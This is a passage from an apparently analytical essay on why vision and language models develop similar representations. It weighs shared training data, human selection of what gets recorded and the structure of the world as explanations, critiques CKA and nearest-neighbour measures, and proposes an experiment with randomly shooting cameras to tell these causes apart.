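| A vision model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The first reason to doubt that shared web data explains the similarity is the comparison between vision models and language models in the bottom row, since these models have few training examples directly in common. CLIP is an exception because it trains on images with captions, but on this measure the captions made almost no difference. DINO, which doesn't use captions, scored 0.306 against Llama 3, and a CLIP model of the same size class scored 0.311.

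Training on captions did seem to affect the neighbour score. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and that this agreement fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. Captions could therefore account for some of the agreement about neighbours while having little effect on the directions.

Web text can also link the two kinds of data, because it includes captions, product descriptions and accounts of what people saw in pictures. A language model trained on it therefore learns indirectly from images. One could remove captions and picture descriptions from a corpus, retrain the language model and see whether its agreement with DINO falls. The corpus would still contain ordinary prose that describes how things look.

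These results are good evidence against the idea that models are alike only because they trained on the same files. Earlier experiments also provide evidence against it. Diffusion models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical faces, and German and English language models arranged translated sentences similarly. Shared examples may still add to the similarity, since the language models in the table scored highest and many have overlapping corpora. But the language models also had more similar objectives than the vision models, which may explain their higher scores.

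People's choices about what to record can make models similar even when the models share no training files. People photograph dogs on leads and write about walking them, so an image model and a text model can both associate dogs with leads.

### ImageNet and captioned web images

The second reason comes from models trained on different image collections. Shang and colleagues compared a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet with a much larger CLIP model trained on captioned web images. Their similarity score was 0.376, not far below the average of 0.45 for pairs of vision models. Masked autoencoders generally scored lower, so the training objective could explain the difference.

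According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that networks trained on ImageNet and Places were compatible. They connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a single learned linear layer, and the combined network still performed well. The networks were compatible even though ImageNet mostly shows objects and Places shows scenes.

But in all these collections, people chose what to photograph. Much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, and its photographs usually show a recognisable object from a convenient distance. CLIP's training images come from the same sort of web pages and may even include copies of ImageNet photographs. Shang and colleagues also report that the choice of dataset had little effect when the training objective stayed the same. This could mean that datasets don't matter much, or that these datasets were too alike for the choice to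 matter.

### What untrained networks have in common

The third reason is that untrained networks of the same design, each with its own random weights, scored close to zero, so architecture alone did not produce the agreement on directions. This result doesn't help determine whether shared web data did, because an untrained network has learned nothing from the web or from the world. Training on either could have produced the similarity.

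In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found the opposite pattern. They gave 14 language models 800 problems on maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Agreement on five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

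They conclude that transformers start out alike because of their architecture, and that training drives them apart.

The CKA figures are weak evidence for this. Two sets of pure noise, spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, have an expected CKA on $n$ inputs of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + n/d}$$

With 800 problems and 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with seven billion parameters, the chance level would be 0.84 if activations were spread evenly. Real activations are not, so the true chance level is probably different, but an uncorrected score of 0.864 could be mostly chance. The figure of 0.612 is also hard to reconcile with the averages of 0.83 to 0.90 that the paper gives for trained models on easy and hard problems. The choice of layers may explain the discrepancy, as CKA fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones.

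Chance can't explain the agreement on neighbours, because the agreement between unrelated representations would be about 0.006. A likely cause is the wording of the problems. An untrained transformer roughly mixes random vectors for the words in a problem, so two problems with many words in common get similar vectors whatever the random weights are. If so, giving one of the two models a paraphrase of each problem should remove most of the agreement between untrained models but much less of the agreement between trained ones.

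Trained models can therefore have a lower similarity score than untrained ones, even when what they share is more meaningful. Two untrained networks may both represent two questions as similar because each contains "train" and "hours", while two trained networks may do so because both questions are about speed. Subtracting one score from the other would not isolate what the models learned.

This also suggests why the two studies disagree. Usama and Chang compared the raw activations, while Shang and colleagues first rescaled them so that every direction varied equally. If untrained networks agree mainly along a few high-variance directions, such as one for text length, the rescaling would hide much of that agreement. Running both procedures on the same untrained networks would show whether this explains the disagreement. Common wording can't explain similarity between an image model and a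 text model, since the image model gets no words.

Usama and Chang also report that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If models were alike because they describe the world correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they solve. That was the case for maths, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Shared errors from the web don't obviously explain the overall result either, because pairs of models had higher CKA when they gave different answers than when they gave the same answer.

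### Disputes about the measurements

Some of the similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of image and text models with a correction for network width and for the number of layers searched. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, so they concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

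Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. It is applied to the highest score across all pairs of layers, and the highest score expected by chance rises with the effective number of dimensions. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They consider it an open question whether models converge overall.

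*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement beyond close neighbours. For each model, it linked all the inputs into one tree with the smallest total length, then checked which links two models shared. After the same correction, more capable models generally shared more links, but agreement on the links' lengths was much weaker. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the neighbour score.

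Neighbour agreement has its own problems, including that it can depend on the size of the collection searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and a language model, agreement on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that agreement rose with better language models but levelled off for recent ones.

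Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer to the original than the ten nearest of a thousand. This fits with agreement at a coarse level, which makes the cause harder to identify because broad categories should survive almost any change in how people collect data. Photographs of dogs look more like each other than like photographs of cars, whoever took them. Agreement on fine details would be a better test, but a picture and its caption contain different details. Agreement between the two kinds of model increased when Huh and colleagues used longer, more detailed captions, but Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not produce agreement on fine details.

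### An experiment that could decide

According to Shang and colleagues, how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure is an open question. Answering it would require training sources that differ both in what they show and in how people selected it. One source could be web photographs, and another could be pictures from cameras that shoot at random times and in random directions. People would still choose where to put those cameras, but not when each picture is taken or which way the camera points.

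Researchers would train the same architecture with the same objective on equal numbers of images, repeating each run with several random starts. They would then test every pair of models on images from both sources. The next table shows how similar the models should be if only one explanation were true.

| Training images of the two models | Shared examples | Human selection | Structure of the world |
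|---|---|---|---|
| The same web photographs | High | High | High |
| Different web photographs of similar places | Low | High | High |
| Web photographs and random pictures of similar places | Low | Low | High |
| Web photographs and random pictures of very different places | Low | Low | Lower |

A network trained on procedural images could provide a reference point for what counts as low similarity. The similarity probably has several causes, and the drop from each row to the next would indicate how much each one contributes. If similarity stayed high in every row, the architecture, the objective or very general properties of images would be more likely causes.

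Existing studies cover parts of this design. For the first two rows, Li and colleagues found that pairs of small networks were usually more similar when they had more training examples in common. Orhan and Lake came closest to testing the third row. Their networks trained on children's head-camera video were nearly as similar to networks trained on YouTube clips or ImageNet photographs as to one trained on adults' head-camera video. This suggests that photographers' usual habits aren't essential to the similarity, but the comparison was rough, and children also choose what to look at.

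Raugel and colleagues trained networks on everyday photographs, satellite images and images of cells, and compared them with the brain. For the fourth row, a next step that would take little work is to compare those networks with one another.

Text is harder because it has no equivalent of a camera that goes off at random. A person, or a program that a person wrote, produced every sentence. An artificial world avoids this problem, and Park's experiment with a map of cities comes close, because no human chose which facts about the cities were worth mentioning. Models trained on two tasks each became similar even when they had no task in common, so a shared world can apparently be enough to make models with the same architecture similar. To extend this to images and text, researchers could build a simulated world that produces both pictures and sentences, then vary which events get recorded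 without changing the world.
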